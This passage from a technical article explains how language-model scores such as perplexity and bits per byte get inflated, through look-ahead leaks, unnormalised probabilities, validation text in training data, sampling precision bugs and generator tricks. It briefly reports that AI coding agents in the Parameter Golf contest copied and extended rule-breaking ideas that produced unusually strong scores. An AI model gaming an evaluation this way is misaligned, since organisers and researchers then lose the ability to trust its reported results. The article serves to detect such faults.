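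The correct conversion adds up the probabilities of the tokens that fit. If $\pi$ is the part of the token already revealed, the next byte $b$ has probability

$$q(b\mid\pi)=\frac{\sum_{t \text{ starting with } \pi b} q(t)}{\sum_{t \text{ starting with } \pi} q(t)}$$

In the example, "a" then gets 0.5, and each of its two possible second bytes gets 0.5 after it.

leon2k2k2k ran the same network and the same PPM-D settings both ways:

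| | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Network alone | 1.083 |
| With PPM-D, probability spread evenly | 1.032 |
| With PPM-D, correct conversion | 1.121 |

The token " today", with its leading space, shows where the false gain comes from. The network's loss on it was 8.85 nats, and the even spread assigns 1.48 of that to each of the six bytes. Under the correct conversion, the space has a loss of 0.01 nats and the last two letters have almost none, while "d" has 4.94, because the network gave a space high probability but divided its probability among many possible next words. PPM-D also predicts the easy bytes well, so the even spread credits it with removing about 1.4 nats from each of them, a loss that the network never incurred. Adding PPM-D therefore lowers the token's loss to 4.86 nats under the even spread but raises it to 9.02 under the correct conversion.

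leon2k2k2k's own entry was among those with the fault. The comparison covers one configuration of PPM-D and one network, so it doesn't show that byte-level statistics can never help. The entries claimed scores between 0.90 and 1.014, most of which would survive a cut-off at 0.9. Paudel and Sheshappanavar report that blending in n-gram statistics was the only technique with a clearly positive effect among already strong entries, and invalid scores of this kind may have contributed to that result.

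### A gate that read the answer

Pull request 1420 had a much smaller leak that was harder to spot. It raised the probability of tokens that recent text suggested, using separate rules for whole tokens, word continuations and word starts. leon2k2k2k's account shows that the code for word continuations first read the token it was about to score, then applied its rule only if that token continued a word.

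Suppose the network gives "ing" a probability of 0.4 and " the" 0.6, and the rule changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. Each pair sums to one, so either would be valid without the gate. With the gate, the program uses the changed values when "ing" occurs and the original values when " the" occurs. Both tokens therefore score 0.6, for a total of 1.2, even though the program normalised its output each time.

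A participant, Gusanidas, found the fault, and the entry's author confirmed that the look-ahead produced these two rules' entire gain of 0.0025 bits per byte. In *Record*, dexhunter (2026) submitted a version with both rules switched off, which the organisers accepted. The rules then came back by accident in an entry that reported 1.0560. After another participant noticed, simon-marcus (2026) disabled them in *Corrected*, and the score rose to 1.0570. The best valid entry in the contest scored 1.0565, so the leak would have been enough to change the winner without making the score look suspicious.

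### Validation documents in the training data

On the last day, several entries beat the leading score by more than 0.01. leon2k2k2k traced this to a shared script for preparing data. The validation set was the first 50,000 documents, but by default the script reserved only the first 10,000 and put the other 40,000 in the training data. These models gave properly normalised probabilities and didn't look ahead, but they had trained on most of the validation set.

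In *Record*, leon2k2k2k, whom GitHub shows as H1cSuNtDr4C0n3S (2026), audited 34 related entries and judged 25 leaky and 8 clean. The remaining entry had reused a leaky model. The default first appeared in an entry on 19 April. One contestant removed it on 27 April by downloading ready-made data, and another brought it back the same day by rebuilding the data locally. The lowest leaky score was 1.0435, against 1.0613 for the best accepted clean entry at the time of the audit. The leaky entries also had other improvements, and nobody had yet measured how much of the gap came from memorised text.

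The fault spread through copying, since every version of the script in the audit was identical. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that most entrants used AI coding agents. When an entry that broke the rules got an unusually strong score, other agents sometimes copied the idea and took it further. On some days hundreds of submissions arrived, too many for staff to inspect by hand, so OpenAI built a bot to flag entries for human review.

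### Look-ahead in research architectures

The same leak can occur inside a network. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks, called experts, and usually sends each token to the few that score highest for it. Zhou and colleagues introduced expert-choice routing in 2022. Under this method, each expert instead receives the tokens that score highest for it, up to a fixed number, so that all experts process the same number of tokens.

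Suppose four tokens have ratings of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and an expert can process only two of them. It processes the first two. If the third token were a different word with a rating of 0.7, the expert would process it instead of the second token. This would change the network's output at the second position, which is its prediction of the third token.

Training rewards a network for using any such signal. With nine layers of 16 experts, the experts make 144 yes-or-no choices about each token, and 16 bits are enough to identify one token from a vocabulary of 50,000. A real network would recover much less information than those choices could carry, and the leak weakens when experts choose from a large pool of unrelated texts. But the validation loss is still too low, and the advantage disappears during generation, when later tokens don't exist yet. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that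 their method might not suit token-by-token generation for this reason. A designer can avoid the problem by having each expert accept or reject a token without comparing it with later ones, and the evaluator then has to remeasure the loss under that rule.

Hybrid models, which combine attention with other ways of passing information along a text, have more places where a leak can occur. Many include a state-space layer, which carries a running summary forward and often processes the text in chunks for speed. If the code for a chunk mixes later tokens into the computation for earlier ones, the model has access to future tokens even when the attention masks are correct. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026) tested this by inserting 192 faults into eight public models. Inspecting the attention masks, which the paper describes as the usual audit, caught none of them. The paper also reports a pre-existing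 defect shared by the code of two released models, Zamba2 and Nemotron-H. Perplexity measured with the affected code may be too low.

### Output functions that rule tokens out

Some architectures break perplexity while keeping their probabilities valid. Softmax gives every token some probability, however small. Entmax, a family of alternatives, gives unlikely tokens exactly zero, so that a program can sample from the distribution without first cutting off a long tail of bad options. In sparsemax, one member of the family, a token with raw score $z_i$ gets

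$$p_i=\max(z_i-\tau,\,0)$$

with $\tau$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. For raw scores of 2, 1.5 and 0, softmax gives 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. Sparsemax gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0. A single occurrence of the third token in the validation text then makes the perplexity infinite.

In *Sparse Text Generation*, published in 2020, Martins, Marinho and Martins proposed several replacements. One adds a small number $\varepsilon$ to every probability and rescales:

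$$p'_i=\frac{p_i+\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon V}$$

This gives a finite, valid perplexity, but for a slightly different model that occasionally picks a token at random. The result also depends on $\varepsilon$. Suppose a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 assigns zero probability to 1 percent of the tokens in the validation text. Lowering $\varepsilon$ from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-9}$ then raises its perplexity by about 4 percent.

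Another replacement, the sparsemax score, is higher for better predictions and always lies between 0 and 1:

$$s(x)=p(x)+\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1-\sum_i p_i^2\Big)$$

For the sparsemax distribution above, the sparsemax score is 0.94 if the first token occurs and 0.19 if the third does. The score is always finite, so it can compare sparse and ordinary models on the same tokens. But it hardly distinguishes a probability of one in a thousand from one in a million, and it doesn't convert to bits per byte. The same paper also suggested the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded relative of KL divergence, between the model's distribution and one that puts all its probability on the token that occurred, but this has the same two limitations.

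### Testing whether a score is valid

Reading the code isn't enough to confirm that a score is valid. Under AnirudhRahul's rerun, another participant posted a review drafted by an automatic classifier. The review found no n-gram cache in the code and recommended accepting it.

A direct test of normalisation is to pick some positions, score every token in the vocabulary at each one, and check that the probabilities sum to one. The code that produces the reported score must also compute these probabilities, with each candidate substituted for the real token. Pull request 972 looked up all 1,024 counts and still divided by the wrong number. Substituting each candidate also exposes a gate that depends on the token being predicted, because the total then exceeds one. A program that predicts bytes needs only 256 candidates.

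An evaluator can find look-ahead by changing later tokens and checking whether earlier outputs change. *The Mask Is Not the Model* runs the network on two texts that differ only in their last token and compares every earlier position in every layer. The leak is in the first layer where the outputs differ, and finding it takes two passes and no training. Anything outside the network needs to be tested the same way. In *Return to the Competition*, anthonymaio describes an entry whose method adjusted the model using the same tokens that it then scored. Another participant exposed this by changing a target token, which altered the predictions at other positions.

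The most complete test is to compress the text and recover it. Arithmetic coding gives each possible next token a slice of the interval from 0 to 1, as wide as its probability, then divides that slice in the same way for each token that follows. A text with probability 0.001, like "The dog barked loudly" in the earlier example, ends up with a slice 0.001 wide, which takes about 10 bits to identify. The decoder rebuilds the text from those bits by running the same model. If the probabilities add up to more than one, the slices don't fit into the interval. If the model needs the next token as input, the decoder can't run it, because it hasn't recovered that token yet. The test also catches tokenisers that discard information. The organisers rejected an entry that turned all text into lower case before scoring it, and its decoder could not have restored the capitals.

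Decoding is slow because the model has to produce one token at a time, and its calculations have to match the encoder's exactly. Decoding a sample of the text is usually enough, provided that the compressed size agrees with the reported score. But a model that has memorised the validation text will pass this test, since it compresses and restores that text very well. Detecting this requires comparing the training and validation documents. In Parameter Golf, the clue was a default value in the script that separated the two sets.

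## Diffusion and other models without an exact likelihood

Some models define valid probabilities that nobody can calculate exactly. The main examples are diffusion language models, which restore a damaged passage step by step instead of writing it from left to right. Their published validation perplexities are upper limits on the true values, and the gap between the two can vary between designs. Many researchers therefore score the text that the models generate, which introduces different errors.

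### How a diffusion model restores a passage

During training, a program picks a noise level $t$ between 0 and 1. In the simplest schedule, it then damages each token of a passage with probability $t$. Masked diffusion replaces the damaged tokens with a blank marker called a mask, while uniform diffusion replaces them with random tokens from the vocabulary. The network reads the whole damaged passage, on both sides of each position, and outputs probabilities for the original tokens.

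To generate text, a diffusion model starts from a passage made up entirely of masks or random tokens and applies its network repeatedly. Each step can restore many tokens at once, so a passage of 1,000 tokens might take 64 steps, while an autoregressive model needs 1,000.

A masked model cannot change a token after filling it in, while a uniform model can revise any token at any step. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction*, give an example of such a revision from a model trained on both masking and uniform noise. At step 127 of 128, a news story contained "in an COMM", which the last step changed to "in an email".

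Models that can revise their tokens have a harder task. Von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, point out that a masked model has to learn to fill in text in every order, not only left to right. A uniform model also has to work out which tokens are noise. Given that information, its task would be the same as a masked model's. Some of the difference in loss between the three kinds of model should therefore be real.

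### Why there is only a bound

The exact probability of a text is a sum over every route by which the model could have produced it. A masked model that reveals 1,000 tokens one at a time can do so in more than $10^{2567}$ orders. Researchers instead damage the real text at random and average the model's losses on the damaged tokens. For masked diffusion with the simplest schedule, this gives

$$-\log q(x)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{masked}}-\log q(x_i\mid \text{visible tokens})\right]$$

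where the average runs over noise levels and choices of masked tokens. The factor $1/t$ makes up for the small number of masked tokens at low noise.

A text of two tokens, "New York", shows where the inequality comes from. Suppose a masked model reveals the tokens one at a time, in either order with equal chance, with these invented probabilities:

| Order | First token | Second token | Product | Loss |
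|---|---|---|---|---|
| "New", then "York" | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 4.61 nats |
| "York", then "New" | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.0004 | 7.82 nats |

The text's true probability is the average of the two products, 0.0052, for a loss of 5.26 nats. The bound is the average of the two losses, 6.21 nats. The model's true perplexity per token is therefore 13.9, while its reported perplexity is 22.4. The gap would be zero if both orders gave the same product, as they would if the model's predictions were fully consistent.

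*Generative Frontiers* (Pynadath, Shi and Zhang, 2026) states the general rule that the bound exceeds the true loss by a KL divergence. This gap is between the distribution of routes that come from damaging the real text and the distribution of routes by which the model would have arrived at that text. In masked diffusion, a route is an order of filling blanks. In uniform diffusion, it also includes every wrong token that stood in each position along the way. The gaps for the two kinds of model are therefore different quantities, and nobody can compute either for a real model. A uniform model with a bound of 3.1 nats per token could still be better than a masked model with a bound of 3.0, if the uniform model's gap is larger by more than 0.1.

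Because an autoregressive model's loss is exact, a diffusion model whose upper bound is below that loss must fit the text better, but a bound above it doesn't show which model fits better. The comparison also requires that both numbers measure the same thing. Von Rütte and colleagues warn that their bits per byte are not directly comparable with autoregressive values, because their figures mix likelihoods with and without a prompt.

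Comparisons within one family are safer because all its members use the same formula. They can still mislead, because the gap also depends on how consistent each model's predictions are, as in the "New York" example.

### Validation loss against task scores

*Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues, 2026) tested how far such bounds can guide a choice of architecture. It compared an autoregressive model with three diffusion models: a masked model, a uniform model called Duo, and Eso-LM, a variant of masked diffusion in which each token depends only on tokens already revealed. Eso-LM can therefore store and reuse earlier computation, so it generates faster, but it predicts less well.

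All four used the same tokeniser, training text and context of 2,048 tokens. At each of five compute budgets, the researchers trained models of many sizes and took the lowest validation loss, then fitted a curve through the five results. The diffusion curves fell about as steeply as the autoregressive one but started higher, so the diffusion models needed a roughly constant multiple of the autoregressive model's compute to reach the same loss. The researchers then trained one 1.7-billion-parameter model of each kind on 2.1 trillion tokens.

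| | Compute needed to match autoregressive loss | Average of six likelihood-based benchmarks | GSM8K after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 1× | 56.9 | 62.9 |
| Masked | about 14× | 46.9 | 58.8 |
| Duo (uniform) | about 23× | 47.1 | 65.8 |
| Eso-LM | about 32× | 41.1 | 33.4 |

The six benchmarks cover common sense and reading comprehension, and a model answers by assigning one option a higher likelihood than the others. The autoregressive model beat the best diffusion model on all six, by 1.2 to 19.3 points. Duo and the masked model had nearly the same average score, despite the large difference in their validation results. Duo scored highest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require the model to write out a solution, although two of the other three models had lower validation loss.

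Duo's 2.9-point lead over the autoregressive model is weak evidence. The test has 1,319 questions, so the lead is about 1.6 standard errors if the two models' mistakes are independent, and each score comes from one model. Its 7-point lead over the masked model is much harder to attribute to chance. Sahoo and colleagues also made every model write its solutions from left to right, one token at a time, so Duo gained nothing from parallel generation in this test and ran at about the same speed as the others. Eso-LM had the worst bound and came last everywhere, so the validation results were of some use as a guide.

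The 14-fold figure for masked diffusion depends on the training loss. Training with the factor $1/t$ in the loss gave a multiple of about 16. Leaving the factor out made training less noisy and lowered the multiple to 14, and the models were still scored with the proper bound.

An earlier comparison came out differently. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained masked and uniform diffusion models with a billion parameters on 96 billion tokens. Masked diffusion was clearly ahead on every measure, including loss, HellaSwag (common sense) and MMLU (knowledge). But their loss for the uniform model reused the loss weights from masked diffusion for noisy tokens and took an average over clean ones, which does not give an exact likelihood bound, whereas Duo has a bound derived for uniform noise. They also tested the models without fine-tuning, and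 Duo's clear win over masked diffusion came after fine-tuning.

Scale may also matter. Von Rütte and colleagues trained uniform models with up to 10 billion parameters and found that masked, uniform and mixed noise converged to similar losses at large compute budgets. That doesn't fit easily with a constant difference between 14-fold and 23-fold. So whether uniform diffusion is the weaker design depends partly on the training recipe.

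### Scoring generated text with a second model

Evaluators usually get around the bound by using generative perplexity. They have the model generate a batch of texts, then measure the texts' perplexity under a second, fixed autoregressive model, often GPT-2 Large. This needs no likelihood from the model being tested, and it reflects how that model generates text. Sahoo and colleagues used it to compare quality at different speeds. The autoregressive model produced the best text but was the slowest. Above 200 tokens per second, Duo or Eso-LM gave the best quality, depending on the speed.

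Validation perplexity depends on the entropy of human text, which is the same for every model, and on the model's divergence from it. Generative perplexity replaces the human text with the model's own. If $Q$ is the tested model, $R$ the scoring model and $L$ the length in tokens,

$$\log \mathrm{GenPPL}=\frac{1}{L}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(Q\|R)+H(Q)\Big]$$

The entropy $H(Q)$ is now that of the model under test, so producing less varied text can lower the model's score. At a fixed divergence, reducing entropy by 0.3 nats per token lowers generative perplexity by 26 percent. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) shows that the best possible score goes to a generator that always outputs the single text with the highest probability under the scoring model, so a perfect copy of the scoring model would score worse.

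Researchers usually guard against this by also reporting unigram entropy, which measures the variety of tokens within each generated text. It catches the crudest failures, such as repeating one word, but smaller differences in entropy still matter. Pynadath and colleagues reversed the ranking of three diffusion models by changing the temperature slightly, while the unigram entropies looked normal throughout.

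They recommend generating at a range of temperatures, plotting generative perplexity against entropy for each model, and comparing models at equal entropy. Human web text has an average entropy of 5.43 nats, and at that value Duo had the lowest generative perplexity of the three. When they instead matched the models on generative perplexity, at about the level of real text, another model, CANDI, had the most varied output. The best model on the same curves therefore depended on which quantity they matched. Sahoo and colleagues' speed comparison has a related weakness. They report that Duo's samples were slightly less diverse than the others, which would have helped its score.

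The method assumes that unigram entropy ranks models in the same order as their true entropy. Franca and Tong built generators that violate this assumption. One of them, Periodic-400, repeatedly lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency. It produces the same nonsense every time, so its true entropy is zero, but its wide vocabulary gives each text high unigram entropy.

| Source of text | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy | MAUVE |
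|---|---|---|---|
| Human web text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 1.000 |
| CoBit-M (diffusion) | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.307 |
| Periodic-400 | 19.6 | 5.93 | 0.004 |
| Plaid (diffusion) | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.896 |
| Autoregressive model | 35.3 | 5.58 | 0.925 |
| Masked diffusion | 110.5 | 5.64 | 0.827 |

MAUVE compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human texts and is close to 1 when they are alike. Periodic-400 scores near zero. Its low perplexity probably comes from repetition. The texts are 1,024 tokens long, so the 400-token list appears about two and a half times, and after the first time the scoring model can predict each token by copying. If it predicted the repeated tokens perfectly, the first 400 tokens would have a perplexity of about 2,000.

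CoBit-M, a trained model, shows a milder form of the same problem. It had the lowest generative perplexity of the trained models but ranked last among them on six measures of similarity to human text, because its samples were too similar to one another. Giving it more generation steps lowered its generative perplexity but made its output less similar to human text.

In the same paper, generative perplexity does better when it is used only to measure how good a single text looks. Nine people compared 35-word openings from 12 trained models, in 300 pairs. Calculated from the published figures, the rank correlation between generative perplexity and the human ratings is 0.66, about the same as the 0.67 that Franca and Tong report for Nemotron, a large language model used as a judge. Most of the disagreement between generative perplexity and the human ratings comes from CoBit-M. But people who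 see one short opening at a time can't notice that a model keeps producing similar texts, and generative perplexity misses this too.

Franca and Tong suggest detecting sameness between texts by measuring how much the token at each position varies across samples. This variation is zero for Periodic-400. The measure does not detect repetition within a text, so they report it alongside unigram entropy and several comparisons with human text.

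Perplexity under a second model can also mislead when the tested model is autoregressive. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) examines methods of steering such models towards or away from a subject. Repetition and text length distorted the perplexity scores, and the ratio of distinct words to total words tracked judgments of fluency more closely than perplexity did.

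### A rounding error that improved the score

For a time, masked diffusion models appeared to beat autoregressive models on generative perplexity. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (2024) traced the result to the numerical precision of the random numbers used for sampling. Scores fell as the number of sampling steps increased, dropping below 15 at around 50,000 steps. One of the generated texts with such scores consisted largely of the word "lane".

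The programs picked each token with the Gumbel-max trick. For every option $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the program draws a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 and chooses the option with the largest value of

$$\log \pi_i-\log(-\log u_i)$$

With perfect arithmetic, this picks each option with exactly its probability. A very unlikely option can be picked only when its $u_i$ is extremely close to 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the largest number below 1 is $1-2^{-24}$, so the random term never exceeds about 16.6, and the least likely options are picked too rarely. In 64-bit arithmetic, the limit is about 36.7.

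Using more steps makes this worse, because a position can stay masked at every step. Early in a run of 2,048 steps, a token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has about one chance in 20 million of appearing at a given position in a given step. The paper's formula implies that 32-bit sampling cuts that chance by about 70 percent, but cuts it by only about 1 percent for a token with a probability of 1 in 100, so the effect is similar to lowering the temperature.

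| Random numbers | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 126.11 | 5.66 |
| 32-bit | 31.24 | 5.17 |
| 64-bit, with the 32-bit limit imposed | 28.64 | 5.12 |

The last row confirms the cause, although each figure is an average over only eight texts. With the fault removed, masked models had perplexities of around 100, and a comparable autoregressive model scored below 40. Unigram entropy had dropped by 0.49 nats, which at a fixed divergence would lower perplexity by a factor of 1.6. Perplexity actually fell by a factor of 4, so the drop in entropy was a poor warning of the fault.

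Researchers soon adopted the correction. *Unifying Autoregressive and Diffusion-Based Sequence Generation* (2025) gives both 32-bit and 64-bit scores for earlier models. *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) converts the network's outputs to 64 bits before sampling, which is now common practice, and Sahoo and colleagues did the same. Older published scores may still contain the error.

### Better text from a worse predictor

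The correction removed an unfair advantage, but it also removed something useful. In *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) deliberately sampled a public masked model with 32-bit numbers and a temperature of 0.9. Its generative perplexity was 41.3 with 64 steps, compared with 107.1 for the standard 64-bit sampler at temperature 1, even with 1,024 steps.

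Either change could merely have made the text less varied, so they devised a test called GroupEval. A language model is given eight texts from one unidentified generator. It scores each text for quality, then groups the usable ones by content and structure. The generator gets a quality score and a diversity score, both out of 10. Eight versions of the same story would get zero for diversity, regardless of their quality.

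Texts need to be judged together because measures that score one text at a time, such as perplexity and unigram entropy, can miss a lack of variety. Amin and colleagues prove that for any two such measures, a generator that can produce only two different texts can achieve any of the best possible trade-offs between their averages.

| Steps | Generative perplexity, standard → sharpened | Quality | Diversity |
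|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 357.6 → 102.2 | 3.85 → 4.36 | 6.00 → 7.57 |
| 64 | 154.9 → 41.3 | 4.69 → 5.00 | 8.28 → 8.79 |
| 256 | 115.5 → 28.1 | 4.92 → 5.99 | 8.67 → 9.02 |
| 1,024 | 107.1 → 21.8 | 5.15 → 5.47 | 8.07 → 8.75 |

Quality and diversity both rose, although unigram entropy fell at every number of steps. Four other judge models also preferred the sharpened sampler on quality each time. Lower generative perplexity went with better text in this case, but judged quality improved far less than one would expect from the perplexities.

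In a second comparison, generative perplexity and the GroupEval judge ranked the models differently. DiDi-Instruct is a model trained to imitate a slower diffusion model in fewer steps. Across eight combinations of sampler and step count, its text had a perplexity 1.5 to 4.7 times lower than the masked model's, whether scored with GPT-2 Large or the much newer Qwen3-8B. The judge rated the masked model higher on quality in seven of the eight combinations, with a tie in the other, and higher on diversity in all of them. Amin and colleagues noticed that DiDi-Instruct often repeated whole passages of sensible text. A repeated passage is easy to predict but contains many different words, so it can lower perplexity without changing unigram entropy much.

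Each of those comparisons used only 40 texts per model, and Amin and colleagues say the scores need fuller human validation. Still, two quite different scoring models agreed, which suggests that replacing GPT-2 with a stronger scorer wouldn't solve the problem.

Sharpening helps because a diffusion model that fills several blanks at once draws each token separately. One blank can become "New" and the next "Angeles" even if the network has learned both city names. Suppose two tokens are each "yes" or "no" with equal probability and should match 70 percent of the time. The sampler randomly assigns each token to one of two equally likely rounds. Half the time both tokens fall in the same round, and they match 50 percent of the time by chance. When they fall in different rounds, the second is drawn based on the first, and a perfect network makes them match 70 percent of the time. Overall they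 match 60 percent of the time, so the output is too random. If sharpening raises the 70 percent to 90, the overall rate becomes 70 percent.

The sharpened network is a worse predictor because it assigns a probability of 90 percent where the true probability is 70 percent. Amin and colleagues found the same effect in trained models. They measured the loss on held-out text for three versions of the masked model at five step counts. Lowering the temperature to 0.9 raised the loss in all 15 cases, by 0.036 to 0.068 nats per token, while generative perplexity fell by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8.

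The mismatch can also affect a choice between two models. A version trained 44 times longer had a lower held-out loss, but its generative perplexity was 1.4 times higher at four steps with the standard sampler. The longer-trained version was better from 64 steps on, and stronger sharpening removed the reversal at few steps. Validation loss measures the network's separate predictions, so it leaves out the errors that come from combining them in parallel. An autoregressive model doesn't make these errors because it draws one token at a time. The validation loss of a diffusion model therefore reflects generation with many steps, even if people will run the model with only a few.

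### Predicting vectors instead of tokens

Some newer designs don't provide even a bound. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes CALM, which predicts several tokens at once by predicting a single vector that represents them. A small separate network compresses each run of four tokens into a vector of 128 numbers, from which it can recover more than 99.9 percent of the tokens. A Transformer then predicts one vector per step, so it takes a quarter as many steps as it would predicting one token at a time.

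An ordinary model can list a probability for every token in its vocabulary, but CALM generates vectors, and there are infinitely many possible vectors. Its last layers combine random noise with the Transformer's output to produce a single vector, and running them again gives another sample. Any given sequence of tokens has a probability under CALM, but the program has no way to calculate it. CALM's training loss can't replace perplexity, because its size depends on how the compressing network arranges its vectors.

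Shao and colleagues therefore propose BrierLM, a score that needs only samples. It builds on the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 for weather forecasts:

$$\mathrm{Brier}(Q,x)=2Q(x)-\sum_{v}Q(v)^2$$

The first term rewards probability on the token that occurs, and the second penalises overconfidence. In the earlier example of tea poured into a cup or a mug, a model whose probabilities exactly match people's usage has an expected score of 0.49, while one that always answers "cup" has −0.01. Without the second term, the model that always answers "cup" would score higher, at 0.495 to 0.490.

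Both terms can be estimated from two samples, $x_1$ and $x_2$, because $\sum_v Q(v)^2$ is the chance that two independent samples are the same:

$$\mathrm{Brier}(Q,x)\approx \mathbb{1}[x_1=x]+\mathbb{1}[x_2=x]-\mathbb{1}[x_1=x_2]$$

Each $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it isn't. The estimate is crude for one position but correct on average over many. BrierLM applies it to runs of one, two, three and four tokens, takes the geometric mean of the four results and multiplies by 100.

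On ordinary Transformers, where both measures are available, BrierLM had a rank correlation of −0.991 with cross-entropy. That is strong agreement, but the comparison used different sizes and training stages of one architecture. It doesn't show that the two measures would agree on how a Transformer compares with CALM, which is the comparison BrierLM is needed for.

| Model | BrierLM | Parameters | Training compute ($10^{20}$ operations) | Compute per generated token ($10^{8}$ operations) |
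|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-S | 6.05 | 281M | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| Transformer-M | 7.07 | 465M | 11.9 | 7.9 |
| Transformer-L | 8.98 | 849M | 22.5 | 15.0 |
| CALM-M | 5.72 | 371M | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| CALM-L | 6.58 | 735M | 7.7 | 4.6 |
| CALM-XL | 8.53 | 1.82B | 19.5 | 9.4 |

The largest CALM model scores about as well as a Transformer with the same training compute would, judging by interpolation between Transformer-M and Transformer-L. Its advantage is at inference, where it needs 37 percent less compute per token than Transformer-L but scores 5 percent lower. It saves compute by handling four tokens at a time. A version of CALM that predicted one token per vector needed more compute than an ordinary Transformer and scored worse.

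The Brier score is twice the sparsemax score from the previous section, minus one, so it is also insensitive to differences between very small probabilities. BrierLM is therefore a poor measure of how well a model predicts rare names and facts.

Shao and colleagues also recommend BrierLM for diffusion models, in place of likelihood bounds. It would score models that use different kinds of noise on the same scale, and it would include the errors from filling several blanks at once. But the score would depend on the sampler as well as the model, so an evaluator would have to fix the number of steps, the temperature and the numerical precision before comparing two architectures.

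## Adding a retrieved distribution to the model's own

Even a valid, exactly computed perplexity can improve while a model's writing stays the same. The best-studied case is a model that looks up similar passages in a store and mixes what it finds into its own predictions. *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) introduced this design as the k-nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM. Adding a store to a finished Transformer, without further training, lowered its perplexity on the Wikipedia articles of WikiText-103 from 18.65 to 16.12. In another test, a model trained on 100 million tokens with a store of 3 billion reached a perplexity of 13.73, better than the 15.17 of a model trained on all 3 billion.

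### How the lookup works

To build the store, a program runs the model over a large text once. At every position it saves the vector with which the network represents the context so far (here a list of 1,024 numbers), along with the token that came next. To predict a new token, the program finds the 1,024 stored vectors closest to the current one and turns their distances into probabilities:

$$r(x)=\frac{\sum_{i:\,v_i=x} e^{-d_i}}{\sum_i e^{-d_i}}$$

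Here $d_i$ is the squared distance to neighbour $i$, and $v_i$ is the token that followed it. Closer neighbours count for more, and a token that followed none of them gets zero. The program then mixes this retrieved distribution $r$ with the model's own distribution $q$:

$$p(x)=\lambda\, r(x)+(1-\lambda)\,q(x)$$

Khandelwal and colleagues found that a weight $\lambda$ of 0.25 on the retrieved distribution gave the lowest perplexity on WikiText-103. The retrieved distribution and the model's own each sum to one, so their mixture does too, unlike the scores from the hashed caches in Parameter Golf.

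Suppose the text so far is "Mendel grew his peas at an abbey in", and the store returns just three neighbours. Two were followed by "Brno", at distances of 1.0 and 2.0, and one by "Vienna", at 2.9. Their weights are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.055, which gives "Brno" 90 percent of the total. With invented probabilities for the model itself, the mixture is:

| Next token | Model alone | Retrieved | Mixed | Change in loss if it occurs |
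|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brno | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.226 | −5.4 nats |
| Vienna | 0.050 | 0.10 | 0.062 | −0.2 nats |
| the | 0.400 | 0 | 0.300 | +0.29 nats |

A token that retrieval misses keeps three quarters of its probability, so its loss rises by at most $-\ln 0.75$, or 0.29 nats. The loss can fall much further on a token to which the model gave a very low probability. Raising "Brno" from 0.001 to 0.226 lowers its loss by 5.4 nats, which more than offsets 18 misses. Retrieval could therefore make 18 of every 19 predictions worse and still lower the perplexity.

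### Mixing tokens and mixing whole texts

The mixture that Theis and colleagues used, with 99 percent noise, scores at most 4.6 nats worse than the good model alone on a whole text, because each text comes entirely from either the noise or the good model. Each token of real writing shifts the odds towards the good model. If the good model gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the noise gives it 1 in 50,000, that one token moves the odds from 99 to 1 against the good model to about 50 to 1 in its favour.

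The kNN-LM mixes the two distributions with the same weight at every token, so a useless component keeps its weight throughout the text. Mixing in 99 percent noise this way would add up to 4.6 nats to the loss on each token, multiplying perplexity by as much as 100. Even at a weight of 0.25, a retrieved distribution with no information would raise perplexity by about a third. The kNN-LM's lower perplexity is therefore good evidence that the retrieved distribution contains information about the text.

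Small amounts of noise still raise perplexity very little. Replacing 1 percent of the distribution with noise at every token raises a perplexity of 10 to at most 10.1, but puts about ten random tokens into every 1,000 that the model generates.

### What happened to the writing

Wang, Song and colleagues (2023) tested whether retrieval improves generated text as well as perplexity in *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*. They used a small GPT-2 with a kNN store, and TRIME, which is trained to use its memory. Zhong, Lei and Chen (2022) built TRIME in *Training Language Models with Memory Augmentation*. During training, the network could draw on other passages in the same batch, which were grouped by shared vocabulary. It thereby learned to represent contexts with the same next token similarly.

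Each model continued 5,000 Wikipedia passages, reading 100 tokens and writing 150.

| | GPT-2 | GPT-2 with retrieval | TRIME without external store | TRIME with external store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation perplexity | 14.8 | 12.6 | 17.0 | 15.5 |
| MAUVE (higher is better) | 0.773 | 0.793 | 0.889 | 0.885 |
| Perplexity under GPT-3 (lower is better) | 13.1 | 14.8 | 23.1 | 24.7 |
| RankGen, relevance to the prompt (higher is better) | 11.7 | 11.7 | 13.0 | 12.3 |
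| Match with names in the original (higher is better) | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Repeated words (lower is better) | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

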